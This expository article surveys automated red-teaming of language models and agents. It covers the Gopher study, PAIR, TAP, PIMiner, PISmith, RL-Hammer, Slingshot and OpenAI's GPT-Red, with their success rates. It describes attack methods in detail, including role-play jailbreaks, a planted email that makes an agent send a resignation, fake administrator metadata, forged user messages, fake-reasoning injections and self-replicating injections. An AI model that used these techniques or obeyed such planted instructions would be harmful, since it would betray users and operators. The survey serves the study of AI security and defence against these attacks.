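# Automated red-teaming agents for finding jailbreaks and prompt injections in AI agents

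## How one language model tests another

Red-teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. Developers of language models first did this by paying people to type in provocative questions and note which ones drew harmful replies. In automated red-teaming, a second language model writes the attacks, and a program can run thousands of them. Developers first used this method on chatbots and now use it on agents as well.

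NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a language model, processes each output (often by calling a function the model selected) and feeds the result into the next prompt. An agent can open a mailbox, read the emails and send a reply itself, rather than just suggesting one as a chatbot would.

### Jailbreaks and injections

Suppose a company offers an email assistant of this kind and instructs it to handle only email and always write in formal English. If a user gets it to draft a scam letter, the user has found a jailbreak, which is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Getting the assistant to answer in rhyme is harmless, but it breaks the company's instructions and so counts as a direct prompt injection, which is a user message that gets a model to break higher-priority instructions from its developer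 or operator.

In an indirect prompt injection, instructions hidden in third-party content, such as an email or web page, steer an agent even though the user has typed nothing unusual. For example, a stranger sends the user an email with a line telling any software that reads it to end every summary with the word "pineapple". When the user asks the agent to summarize the morning's mail, the agent reads that line, follows it, and adds "pineapple" to the end of the summary.

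Sources differ slightly on how to separate jailbreaks from prompt injections. NIST counts jailbreaks as one kind of direct prompting attack and notes that an indirect injection can carry a jailbreak. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's paper on an attacker the company trained, treats jailbreaks and injections as separate categories.

Prompt injections work because the model receives trusted instructions and untrusted data in a single stream of text. NIST compares this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands in a field meant for data. Developers respond by training models to prioritize system and developer messages over the user's, and the user's over tool outputs. But because the model learns this ranking, it can fail on wording that the training didn't cover.

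When a chatbot fails, it produces text that someone still has to act on, whereas an agent can take the harmful action itself. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that the company's automated attacker devised against its browser agent. The attacker planted an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. The possible damage is roughly as broad as the agent's permissions, which in a browser can include moving money and deleting files.

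Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security firm Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as their human users. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models, and succeeded at least once against every model.

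### What every method shares

In automated red-teaming, an attacker model writes attacks against a target, which can be a model or an agent, and a judge decides whether each attack succeeded. The choice of judge depends on the goal, the outcome the attacker has to bring about. If the goal is to make an agent send a certain email, a few lines of code can check the outbox. Deciding whether a reply is offensive takes a trained classifier or another language model, and those make mistakes. A query budget limits how many times the attacker may query the target.

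A test also needs a threat model, which defines what the attacker may see and change. Without one, the results can be misleading, because an attacker that can rewrite the agent's own settings will win every time, and few outsiders can do that. In Wallace and colleagues' threat model, the attacker may alter either a single tool response, such as one search result, or a small set of unprivileged files, but never the file that holds the user's standing instructions to the agent. It sees the user's latest message and the original text it is about to replace, and it may query the target a limited number of times. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks these rules, and the attacker gets no reward for it.

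Most methods assume black-box access, meaning the attacker can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see the target's weights. This is enough for an adaptive attack, which the attacker revises based on how the target behaves, unlike a static attack, which is fixed in advance. Developers often give the attacker more access when testing their own models. The attacker that OpenAI ran against Atlas could read the target's reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outside users. OpenAI presents this as an advantage over real adversaries. The extra access does help with finding vulnerabilities, but a success rate measured with it is a poor estimate of how often an outside attacker would succeed.

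The standard score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which an attack succeeds. ASR@k counts a case if any of k attempts succeeds, so it can only stay level or rise as k grows. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports tests on an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate was 57% with one attempt per attack and 80% with 25. If every attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, the second figure would have been 1 − 0.43²⁵, or almost 100%. The cases must therefore have differed a great deal, with some attacks succeeding on the first attempt and about a fifth failing all 25 times. The average also hides differences in severity between the five tasks, which ranged from sending an innocuous email to running a malicious script.

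Some papers omit the k. Wallace and colleagues, for example, write "ASR" for the share of cases in which at least one attack succeeds, which is ASR@k as defined above.

### The Gopher experiment

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the approach at DeepMind. Its example of a failure to avoid is Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within 16 hours in 2016 after users provoked it into racist posts. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one. Paid testers can find such gaps, but their cost limits the number and variety they find.

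An attacker model generates test cases, the target replies to each, and a classifier picks out the harmful replies. The method needs only black-box access to the target. The main target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters that DeepMind had pretrained on internet text and other sources. The chatbot consisted only of Gopher and a written preamble describing a respectful and polite assistant. The attacker was also Gopher, with a different prompt. The classifier was a much smaller version of Gopher, with 1.4 billion parameters, trained further on conversations labelled for offensiveness.

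They compared four ways of generating the questions:

- **Zero-shot.** The attacker continues a one-line prompt that opens a numbered list of questions to ask someone. Nobody supplies examples. The team sampled until they had half a million distinct questions.
- **Stochastic few-shot.** The prompt now includes five of those zero-shot questions as examples, drawn at random but with heavy odds on the ones that worked. A question's chance of selection is proportional to e^(r/0.1), where r is the classifier's probability that the reply was offensive. A question with r near 1 is therefore some 22,000 times as likely to appear as one with r near 0.
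- **Supervised learning.** The team trained the attacker further on the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive replies, with a single pass over the data so that it would not merely memorise them.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The attacker writes a question, receives a reward that grows with r, and shifts towards whatever earned more. It starts from the supervised version.

Reinforcement learning alone would tend to make the attacker settle on one successful question and repeat it. The team therefore added a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the attacker's probabilities for the next word with those it had before this training, and it is zero when they are the same. Training minimises α × (KL penalty) + (1 − α) × (reinforcement-learning loss). Raising α keeps the attacker closer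 to its original, more varied behaviour but puts less weight on reward.

The results below are for the full-size attacker. Self-BLEU measures how much each question's wording overlaps with other questions from the same source, so a higher score means less variety. The last row comes from 2,598 opening questions that paid human adversaries wrote for an earlier dataset.

| Source of questions | Replies judged offensive | Questions judged offensive | Self-BLEU |
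|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 |
| Stochastic few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 |
| Human adversaries | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 |

The zero-shot rate of 3.7% amounts to 18,444 failures across half a million questions, with each question counted separately. Someone who asked all of them would have been certain to get at least one offensive reply. Perez and colleagues make the general point that an adversary needs only one success, while defenders have to stop every attack.

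The attacker at the other end of the table succeeds more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contain the word "invisible". They are variations on asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. This narrowing to a few attack patterns that earn reward during training is now known as mode collapse, and it makes the success rate misleading. The last attacker succeeds eleven times as often as the zero-shot one, but its coverage, meaning how many of the distinct ways to break the target it finds, may well be worse. When the team grouped the zero-shot failures by topic, they found problems a developer could fix. The chatbot played along with questions about a day without consequences, and it turned vulgar when asked about its most embarrassing moment.

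There is a tradeoff between success and diversity, though it is less strict than the table suggests. A smaller attacker, with 7 billion parameters and few-shot prompting, reached 13.4% with a Self-BLEU of 33.7, beating the human questions on both success and diversity. Diversity fell steeply when reinforcement learning pushed for the highest success rates. The problem persisted with better models. In a later post on red-teaming, OpenAI wrote that automated attackers often repeat known strategies or produce novel attacks that do not work.

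At α = 0.4, the attacker's questions were roughly as difficult and varied as the human ones. But the attacker had an advantage, because it had trained on this chatbot's own failures, whereas the human adversaries had written their questions for other chatbots. People and models also found different failures, which is a better reason to use both than any ranking of the two. More than a third of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the zero-shot ones, and 37 of the 100 phrases most closely tied to offensive replies never occurred in the human dataset.

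The team also looked for other kinds of failure and used different methods to detect them. A pattern-matching program found phone numbers in 3,206 of 100,000 replies to questions that asked for one, and some were real numbers that the chatbot presented as its own. A search for runs of 13 consecutive words from the training data found 1,709 leaks. In longer conversations, where the attacker wrote every user turn, offensive replies generally became more frequent as the conversation went on.

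Perez and colleagues identify two weaknesses, both of which come from using language models for the work. A biased attacker is more likely to write about some topics and groups than others, so whole areas may go almost untested. To counter this, they generate many test cases and prompt the attacker to cover particular subjects. A biased classifier is a worse problem, because people can check its false alarms but will not see the failures it misses. Lowering its threshold catches more of these failures but also raises more false alarms.

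Their own judge, a classifier, at first marked the attacker's questions as offensive 3.5 times as often as the chatbot's replies. The human adversary always spoke first in its training data, so it had learned to associate speaking first with being offensive. The team corrected for this by putting "Hello" before each question. The classifier was right 84.5% of the time on its benchmark. Its error rate on ordinary chat must have been far lower, because it flagged only 3.7% of the replies. But if it wrongly flagged even 1% of the harmless ones, those errors would account for nearly 5,000 of the 18,444 failures. The same classifier also supplied both the reward and the score for the attackers trained by reinforcement learning, so some of that 42% could reflect skill at fooling the classifier.

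The study did not test agents or tools, and its target, the Gopher chatbot, had not been trained to refuse. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had people attack several kinds of model at Anthropic. Larger models were harder to break when they had been trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless, but there was no such trend among models that, like the Gopher chatbot, had only a prompt telling them to behave. Developers now train frontier models to refuse harmful requests, so the Gopher percentages are weak evidence about them. The attackers that wrote single questions also never revised a question after reading the reply, as later methods such as PAIR and TAP do.

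## Attackers that search: PAIR, TAP and attackers with memory

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) gives the attacker the feedback that the Gopher attackers lacked. Chao, Robey and colleagues designed it to find jailbreaks with black-box access and no training (*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, 2023).

### PAIR

Whoever runs PAIR gives the attacker an objective, which is a piece of harmful content that the target should produce. Each round then has four steps:

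1. The attacker writes a prompt meant to draw out that content.
2. The target answers. It sees only the new prompt and nothing from earlier rounds.
3. The judge reads the prompt and the answer and decides whether they amount to a jailbreak.
4. If they do, the search ends. If not, the program adds the prompt, the answer and the verdict to the attacker's conversation, and the attacker writes its next prompt with that whole history in view.

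The attacker's system prompt recommends role-play, logical argument or an appeal to authority. It also includes examples and instructs the attacker to assess its last attempt before writing another. Role-play worked best by far. On its own, it found 82 jailbreaks against Vicuna, an open chatbot, compared with 88 for all three approaches together.

A stream is a series of rounds that share one history. PAIR runs N streams in parallel (its breadth), each for at most K rounds (its depth), so it sends the target at most N × K queries. The standard setting is 30 streams of up to 3 rounds, or at most 90 queries. Chao and colleagues kept the streams short because most successes came in the first or second round, and because attackers given more than 50 rounds got stuck in loops. With three rounds, an attacker can revise its prompt only twice, so much of PAIR's success must come from running 30 separate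 streams, and less from refinement than its name suggests.

Chao and colleagues tested PAIR on the 100 behaviours in JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests in ten categories. The attacker was Mixtral, an open model, and the judge was Llama Guard, a classifier they chose partly because it raises few false alarms. PAIR found a jailbreak for 88% of the behaviours on Vicuna, 73% on Gemini Pro, 51% on GPT-3.5 and 48% on GPT-4. The rate was only 4% on Llama-2, 3% on Claude Instant 1.2 and 0% on Claude 2.1, which Chao and colleagues attributed to those models' extensive safety training. These are ASR@90 figures in the notation used earlier. The models are long out of date.

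The choice of attacker mattered too. PAIR's success rate against Vicuna was 88% with Mixtral as the attacker but 69% with GPT-3.5, possibly because GPT-3.5's safety training made it less likely to write attacks. When Chao and colleagues removed the examples from the attacker's instructions, success dropped from 93% to 76%. Removing the self-assessment instead lowered it to 87%, but that six-point drop could easily be noise, because the same full set-up had scored 88% in the main experiment.

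The main alternative at the time was GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which uses the target's weights to search for a string of tokens, usually gibberish, that triggers a harmful answer. GCG tried 512 candidates in each of 500 rounds, or about 256,000 queries per behaviour, and succeeded on 56% of behaviours for Vicuna and 2% for Llama-2. PAIR's successes on Vicuna took 10 queries on average. A typical PAIR run took 34 seconds and cost under three cents, while GCG took almost two hours on a data-centre GPU. The "twenty queries" in the PAIR paper's title slightly understates the number needed for GPT-4, where successes took 24 queries on average. That average excludes failed attempts, which use the whole query budget.

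### TAP

PAIR's streams share no information and start from almost the same instructions. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) found that many of the opening prompts followed nearly identical strategies. It also found that most of the attacker's prompts had drifted from the objective, and that having one such prompt in the history made the next more likely to drift too.

Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) grows a tree of prompts. In each round the attacker writes four variations of every prompt still in the tree, and each branch keeps its own history. A second language model, the evaluator, then deletes the variations that no longer ask for the original information. If the objective is to learn how to cut down a stop sign, the evaluator deletes a prompt about repairing a fallen one without using a query to the target. The program sends the remaining prompts to the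 target, and the evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10. A 10 counts as a jailbreak and ends the search. Otherwise the program keeps the ten prompts with the highest scores and begins another round, up to a limit of ten rounds. PAIR is the special case with one variation per round and no pruning.

These settings allow up to 340 queries if the evaluator never deletes a prompt for being off topic. The first round produces 4 prompts and the second produces 4 × 4 = 16, of which ten are kept. Each of the other eight rounds can produce 10 × 4 = 40, so the total is 4 + 16 + 8 × 40 = 340. Mehrotra and colleagues give a formula that counts one extra round and comes to 380, and they also quote a looser bound of 400.

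The TAP paper compares TAP with PAIR on 50 harmful requests, with Vicuna as the attacker and GPT-4 as the evaluator. Its query averages include failed searches, unlike PAIR's original figures.

| Target | PAIR: success | PAIR: mean queries | TAP: success | TAP: mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 94% | 14.7 | 98% | 11.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56% | 37.7 | 76% | 23.1 |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 39.6 | 90% | 28.8 |
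| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 47.1 | 84% | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 40.3 | 94% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55.0 | 60% | 116.2 |
| Llama-2 | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 66.4 |

On the GPT models, TAP succeeded more often than PAIR and used fewer queries. Some of its lead on Claude 3 Opus may come from being allowed more queries, since it averaged almost 120 there. PAIR's limit in these tests appears to have been 60, because it never succeeded against Llama-2 and averaged exactly 60 queries on that model.

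Another reason for caution is that GPT-4 both steered TAP's search and judged whether it had succeeded, and it wrongly counted 13% of failed attacks as successes. The search stops at the first score of 10, so each extra query adds another chance of a false positive. When Mehrotra and colleagues labelled the answers by hand, without knowing which method had produced them, TAP's lead over PAIR on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 40 percentage points to 18.

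They also removed TAP's two additions one at a time, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. Without branching, success fell from 84% to 48%, even though they ran that version up to 40 times per request and counted the request as a success if any run worked. Without off-topic pruning, success fell to 72%, or six fewer of the 50 requests, and the average number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4. Pruning was meant to save queries, but it probably also raises success, because only ten prompts survive each round and off-topic ones can crowd out useful ones.

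Both methods are still used as standard tests, and newer models vary widely in how well they resist them. *aiXamine* (2026) reports robustness scores under PAIR (higher is safer) of 96 for Claude 4.5, 75 for GPT-5, 38 for Grok 4.1 and 20 for Gemini 3. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which counted a jailbreak only if at least four of five judges agreed, PAIR and TAP succeeded in about 8% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and about 5% on Claude Fable 5. Such figures are hard to compare across papers. For example, TAP's success rate on GPT-4o was 94% in Mehrotra and colleagues' tests but 36% in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026).

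### Search against agents

PAIR and TAP need little change to write indirect prompt injections instead of jailbreaks. But the task is different, because a planted instruction has to suit whatever the user asked for as well as the attacker's goal.

*PISmith* (Yin, Geng et al., 2026) compares search-based attackers with trained ones on InjecAgent, a benchmark for indirect prompt injection. The trained attackers are the paper's own, also called PISmith, and the earlier RL-Hammer, both trained by reinforcement learning. Where the table gives two figures, they are ASR@1 and ASR@10.

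| Target | PAIR | TAP | Plain reinforcement learning | RL-Hammer | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 24% | 40% | 46% / 60% | 94% / 100% | 99% / 100% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 32% | 54% | 61% / 75% | 95% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| GPT-5 nano | 1% | 8% | 11% / 24% | 86% / 96% | 95% / 100% |

*Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), written by the same four researchers as the original paper, reprints these results to argue that search lags behind reinforcement learning. It gives only ASR@10 figures for the trained attackers, whereas Yin and colleagues label the search results ASR@1. Using ASR@1 for both shrinks the gap only slightly for RL-Hammer and PISmith. But plain reinforcement learning then barely beats TAP, so training alone does not explain the gap.

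The query budgets don't match either. PAIR ran 10 streams of 5 rounds, so it could make up to 50 queries per case. TAP had a branching factor of 3, a width of 5 and a depth of 5, which allows 57 by the same calculation as before. A trained attacker uses one query for a single attempt, but only after thousands during training. Yin and colleagues give full query counts for a separate set of tests without agents. In those tests, PISmith used 15,000 queries in training and then 10 per case, while PAIR averaged 43.8 per case. At those rates, PAIR uses fewer queries in total if there are fewer than about 440 cases to test.

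Every column used the same attacker, Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters. This makes the comparison fairer, but PAIR and TAP rely on the attacker to work out why its last attempt failed, and a model this small may do that badly. The table is therefore good evidence that training greatly helps a small attacker, but weaker evidence about how well search works with a strong one.

### PIMiner: search with a memory

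Wang and colleagues have a different explanation for the gap. PAIR and TAP start afresh on every case, so whatever the attacker worked out about a target is lost when the next case begins. Training by reinforcement learning carries such lessons from case to case in the attacker's weights. Their system, PIMiner, keeps the lessons in text files instead. It has four parts:

- **Strategy library.** Each file describes one type of attack, with a general template, worked examples, the targets and tasks it suits, and the conditions under which it fails. The library starts out empty apart from a blank form.
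- **Router.** For each new case, a language model reads short summaries of the files and picks up to three. If nothing fits, it can pick the blank form, and the attacker then starts from scratch.
- **Iterative attack.** The attacker makes up to ten attempts. It sees the chosen files, the full history of the current case and condensed notes on earlier cases with the same target and dataset. Before each new attempt it has to analyse why the last one failed.
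- **Digester.** After a whole dataset, another model sorts the successes by how they worked. It adds an example to an existing file, widens that file's scope, or opens a new file if the mechanism is new. Repeated failures narrow a file's scope.

AutoDAN-Turbo had already built a library of jailbreak strategies. *AutoPI* (2026), a later paper on injection attacks, treats PIMiner as AutoDAN-Turbo's counterpart for prompt injection.

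Wang and colleagues built the library on four targets, using 20 training cases from each of two agent benchmarks, IPIArena and AgentDojo. During training, the attacker could watch every step the target took. In testing, the attacker saw only the target's final output and whether the attack had worked, and the library no longer changed. The library's files described seven types of attack, but about 80% of the examples came from two types: presenting the malicious action as a required procedure and forging a message from the user.

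These are the ASR@10 results on unseen cases, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the attacker:

| Target | IPIArena (21 cases) | AgentDojo (30 cases) | Target used in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.2% | 86.7% | No |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.9% | 53.3% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 40.0% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8% | 3.3% | No |

These rates are imprecise because there are so few cases. The 4.8% for Claude Opus 4.5 is one success in 21, so the true rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 24%. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are four cases apart on each benchmark. The drop from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 is larger and appears on both benchmarks.

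PIMiner also scored 100% on all three small GPT models in 30 InjecAgent cases. That doesn't show what memory adds over PAIR and TAP, because PIMiner used a frontier model as its attacker and they used Qwen3-4B. The ablation is better evidence because it holds the attacker model fixed. Wang and colleagues ran it on IPIArena with two cheaper attackers, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, against four targets that PIMiner had not trained on. The library and the notes together raised the average ASR@10 by 19.8 points for Haiku and 17.8 for Sonnet over an attacker that remembers only the current case, as PAIR's does. Those gains amount to roughly 15 to 17 extra successes in at most 84 pairings of case and target. Removing either the library or the notes lowered the average.

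The diagnosis seems right but incomplete. Memory helps, but by much less than the 46 to 99 points that separate PAIR and TAP from the best trained attackers on InjecAgent, and the weak attacker probably accounts for a good part of the rest of that gap. Wang and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.5 out of the ablation because so few attacks on it succeeded, so we don't know whether memory helps against the most resistant target.

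PIMiner and PISmith are closer on AgentDojo, a harder benchmark in which the agent must choose the right tool and fill in valid details. PIMiner trails PISmith on GPT-4o mini (73% vs. 78%) and GPT-4.1 nano (63% vs. 81%) but leads on GPT-5 nano (53% vs. 38%). That lead depends on which version of PISmith is used, since Yin and colleagues report that one trained on broader data reached 75% on GPT-5 nano.

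Wang and colleagues put the cost of training PIMiner at about $20, but this covers only queries to the targets. The attacker, router and digester also used about $127 of Claude Opus 4.7 at list prices. A subscription covered that usage, but a developer without one would pay nearly $150 in total. By comparison, they estimate that reinforcement learning would need more than $100 of queries to a target such as GPT-5, not counting the computing power required for training.

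## Trained attackers and commercial tools: GPT-Red and Shade

Unlike PIMiner, which writes its lessons down, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning learns only from a score. In the simplest version, which Yin and colleagues use for PISmith, an attack scores 1 if the target carries out the injected task and 0 if it doesn't.

### Learning from rare successes

Many of these attackers are trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The attacker writes several attacks for the same case, and each one gets an "advantage" that compares its reward with those of the rest of the group:

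advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training then makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while limiting the size of each update.

If one attack in a group of eight succeeds, the mean reward is 1/8 = 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. The success gets an advantage of 0.875 ÷ 0.331, about +2.65, and each failure gets −0.125 ÷ 0.331, about −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group.

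This is why robust targets are hard to train against. If each attack has a 1% chance of success, only about 8% of groups contain a success. If the chance is 0.1%, fewer than 1% do, and the other groups waste their queries. The attacker also reinforces whatever wording happened to work in the rare successes, so its attempts become more alike and it is less likely to find anything else. Yin and colleagues tracked this through the attacker's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over possible next words. With plain GRPO, entropy collapsed while the average reward was still close to zero. This is mode collapse, as with the Gopher attacker that kept asking about being invisible, but here it happens before the attacker has found anything that works well.

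RL-Hammer (2025) addresses the shortage of successes by training against an easy target and a robust one together. The easy target provides successes from the start, and some of the attacks that work on it may also work on the robust one. *Heads of Security* (2026), which used RL-Hammer to test a defence, gives a full training recipe. The attacker, an open Llama model with 8 billion parameters, made eight attempts at each of 310 InjecAgent cases in each of 40 passes, for a total of 99,200 attacks. The recipe sets the KL penalty to zero, which removes the term that kept some of the Gopher attackers close to their original, more varied behaviour.

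PISmith needs only one target and changes the training formula in two ways:

- **Entropy bonus.** When the attacker's entropy falls below a set level, training rewards it for being less predictable. The bonus is largest when successes are rarest. It switches off above that level, because a permanent bonus would push the attacker towards gibberish.
- **Extra weight on successes.** When the share of successes in a group is below a threshold, training multiplies their advantage by up to 5. With a threshold of 25%, for example, the multiplier for one success in eight would be 3, which raises its advantage from 2.65 to about 7.9. The failures keep their −0.38.

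Yin and colleagues tested both changes against Meta-SecAlign-8B, an open model trained to resist injections, on 13 benchmarks that don't involve agents. Plain GRPO averaged an ASR@1 of 5%. Adding only the extra weight raised that to 9%, only the entropy bonus to 57%, and both to 87%. The bonus matters more because the extra weight does nothing until there are successes to apply it to. RL-Hammer averaged 48%. PISmith had trained on only 100 examples from one of the 13 benchmarks, and adding 200 examples from two others raised its average to 99%.

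In *Learning to Inject* (2026), the reward depends on both a utility score and whether the attack worked, and is given only after the whole attack has been written and tested.

*David vs. Goliath* (Nellessen and Kachman, 2026) presents Slingshot, which also uses reinforcement learning, but to train an agent that jailbreaks another agent in conversation. The attacker has no tools and plants nothing in the target's data. It has to talk the target into making a tool call that the target would normally refuse, such as one that reveals a passport number, and a program checks whether the call took place. Like RL-Hammer, Slingshot trains against an easy and a hard target, but its targets differ only in whether the system prompt includes an instruction to be vigilant about security.

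Slingshot also gives failed attacks partial credit. A judge rates how coherent each attack's strategy is, and a refusal halves the reward, so a failed attempt rated 0.6 earns 0.6, or 0.3 if the target refused. The attacker can therefore learn even from a group of attempts that all fail. On the hardest unseen tasks, Slingshot succeeded 67.0% of the time against a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, compared with 1.7% for the baseline. Without the judge's ratings, it reached 58.5%. Training took a modest 156 GPU-hours. The attacker could hold a long conversation, but it mostly settled on short messages phrased like instructions rather than gradual persuasion.

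### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

PISmith and Slingshot train small attackers on narrow sets of tasks. OpenAI announced GPT-Red in July 2026 and built it from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time. OpenAI used about as much computing power to train GPT-Red as it did for the reinforcement learning of its recent production models. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest safety training run ever documented.

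The threat model described earlier limits GPT-Red to one tool response or a few unprivileged files. GPT-Red works much like a human tester with a terminal. It writes a draft attack to a file and passes the file to a query tool, which inserts the draft at the chosen place and runs the target. The tool can return everything the target did, the probabilities the target gave to its words, and feedback from judges. An outside attacker would rarely see all of this. GPT-Red can also write code to test many drafts at once. In one logged run, it tried several variants of an attack five times each and counted the results before choosing which to submit.

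Wallace and colleagues compared this kind of step-by-step revision with independent attempts, giving an untrained attacker the same number of queries for each. Revision worked better, and its advantage grew with the number of queries. PAIR's attackers had gained little from long revision, so a stronger attacker model probably makes better use of feedback.

GPT-Red learned by self-play, meaning that OpenAI trained the attacker and its targets against each other at the same time. Each round has seven steps:

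1. The program picks a task environment, made up of a conversation and a set of files, and one of several targets.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually in a tool response, and gives the attacker a goal, such as leaking an API key.
3. The attacker tries drafts on the target and submits one. The program discards the test runs.
4. Automatic checks decide whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns 0.
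5. The program inserts the attack and lets the target carry on from that point.
6. It works out a reward for each side.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

For indirect injections, the attacker is rewarded if its attack is valid and achieves the goal. The target must ignore the injection and finish the user's task, so it can't do well by refusing everything. If it ignores the injection but fails the task, neither side succeeds. For direct injections, a program usually checks whether the target broke a rule, and the rewards are often zero-sum.

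Jailbreaks are harder to score. A judge compares the target's answer with the most harmful answer possible and gives the attacker a higher reward the closer the two are. An attacker could cheat by putting the harmful content in its own message and asking only for a translation. The checks reject such attacks, along with any that don't resemble a plausible user conversation.

In smaller experiments, targets trained against a self-play attacker became robust faster than those trained against a fixed attacker, and also ended up more robust. Training only the attacker made it less effective against unfamiliar targets and more prone to mode collapse. OpenAI also saw mode collapse in self-play with a single target, so it trained GPT-Red against many.

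### GPT-Red and human attackers

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a public prompt injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. In its announcement, OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for humans.

Some of that gap comes from access to the target and some from training. GPT-5.5, which lacks GPT-Red's training, roughly matched the human figure when it wrote a single attack and could not query the target. It did much better with the query tool, and GPT-Red did better still, even when both made the same number of queries.

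It isn't clear what the 13% for GPT-5.1 measures, because OpenAI doesn't explain how it arrived at the figure. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) gives the full results of the contest, which is the same one NIST reported on. People succeeded in between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts, depending on the target. They broke a much larger share of scenarios, and the lowest share was 13 of 37 (35%), against Claude Opus 4.5. The 13% matches neither the per-attempt nor the per-scenario results.

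OpenAI may have calculated the human figure by rerunning a collection of the human attacks on GPT-5.1 and averaging the results. Many of those attacks could have been written for other models, whereas GPT-Red tuned its own to GPT-5.1. If the human figure were instead the share of scenarios that at least one person broke, it should be at least 35%, though it took hundreds of people to break that many. GPT-Red would still be ahead, but by much less than 84% to 13%.

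Wallace and colleagues caution that the result doesn't make GPT-Red better than people in general, since people may find scenarios or types of attack that it would not. The test couldn't have shown whether they would, because the contest's organisers had already fixed the scenarios and goals.

### A vending machine and ten coding tasks

OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on a live agent that runs a vending machine in its office. The agent, built by Andon Labs, talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red had three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, get the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. After practising on a simulation, it attacked the real agent and achieved all three. The successful attack included fake metadata marking the message as coming from a trusted administrator.

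This is good evidence that an attack developed in simulation can work on a live agent. It is weaker evidence about what an outside attacker could do, because the simulation closely matched the real system and gave GPT-Red access to the agent's tool calls.

In the other case study, GPT-Red and a GPT-5.5 not trained as an attacker attempted the same ten data-theft tasks against Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on GPT-5.4 mini. Both attackers could choose which task to work on next and apply lessons from one task to another, as PIMiner does. Across three runs each, they did about equally well on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to succeed at harder ones. With only ten tasks, the size of the advantage is uncertain, but the pattern suggests that training helps most where a capable model would otherwise stall.

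In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had found prompt injections that agents copied into their own emails and files, though only in simulation (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*).

### What the attacks did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to make its own models more robust, and it used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The table converts all results to the share of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better.

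| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All of GPT-Red's attempts | Direct | 0.05% |
| Fake reasoning | Direct | 4.1% |
| Human attacks from the contest | Indirect | 0%, after correcting one grading error |
| New GPT-Red attacks on the contest's scenarios | Indirect | Under 4% |
| Held-out strong attacks, datasets and domains | Indirect | 11% to just under 50% |

The "fake reasoning" attacks imitate the target's chain of thought so that the target mistakes the attacker's instructions for its own conclusions. They succeeded 94.8% of the time against GPT-5.1, so the drop to 4.1% is the clearest improvement in the set. Human contestants had used the same idea, and Dziemian and colleagues found that it succeeded in 4.3% of attempts, the highest rate among the 27 strategies they identified.

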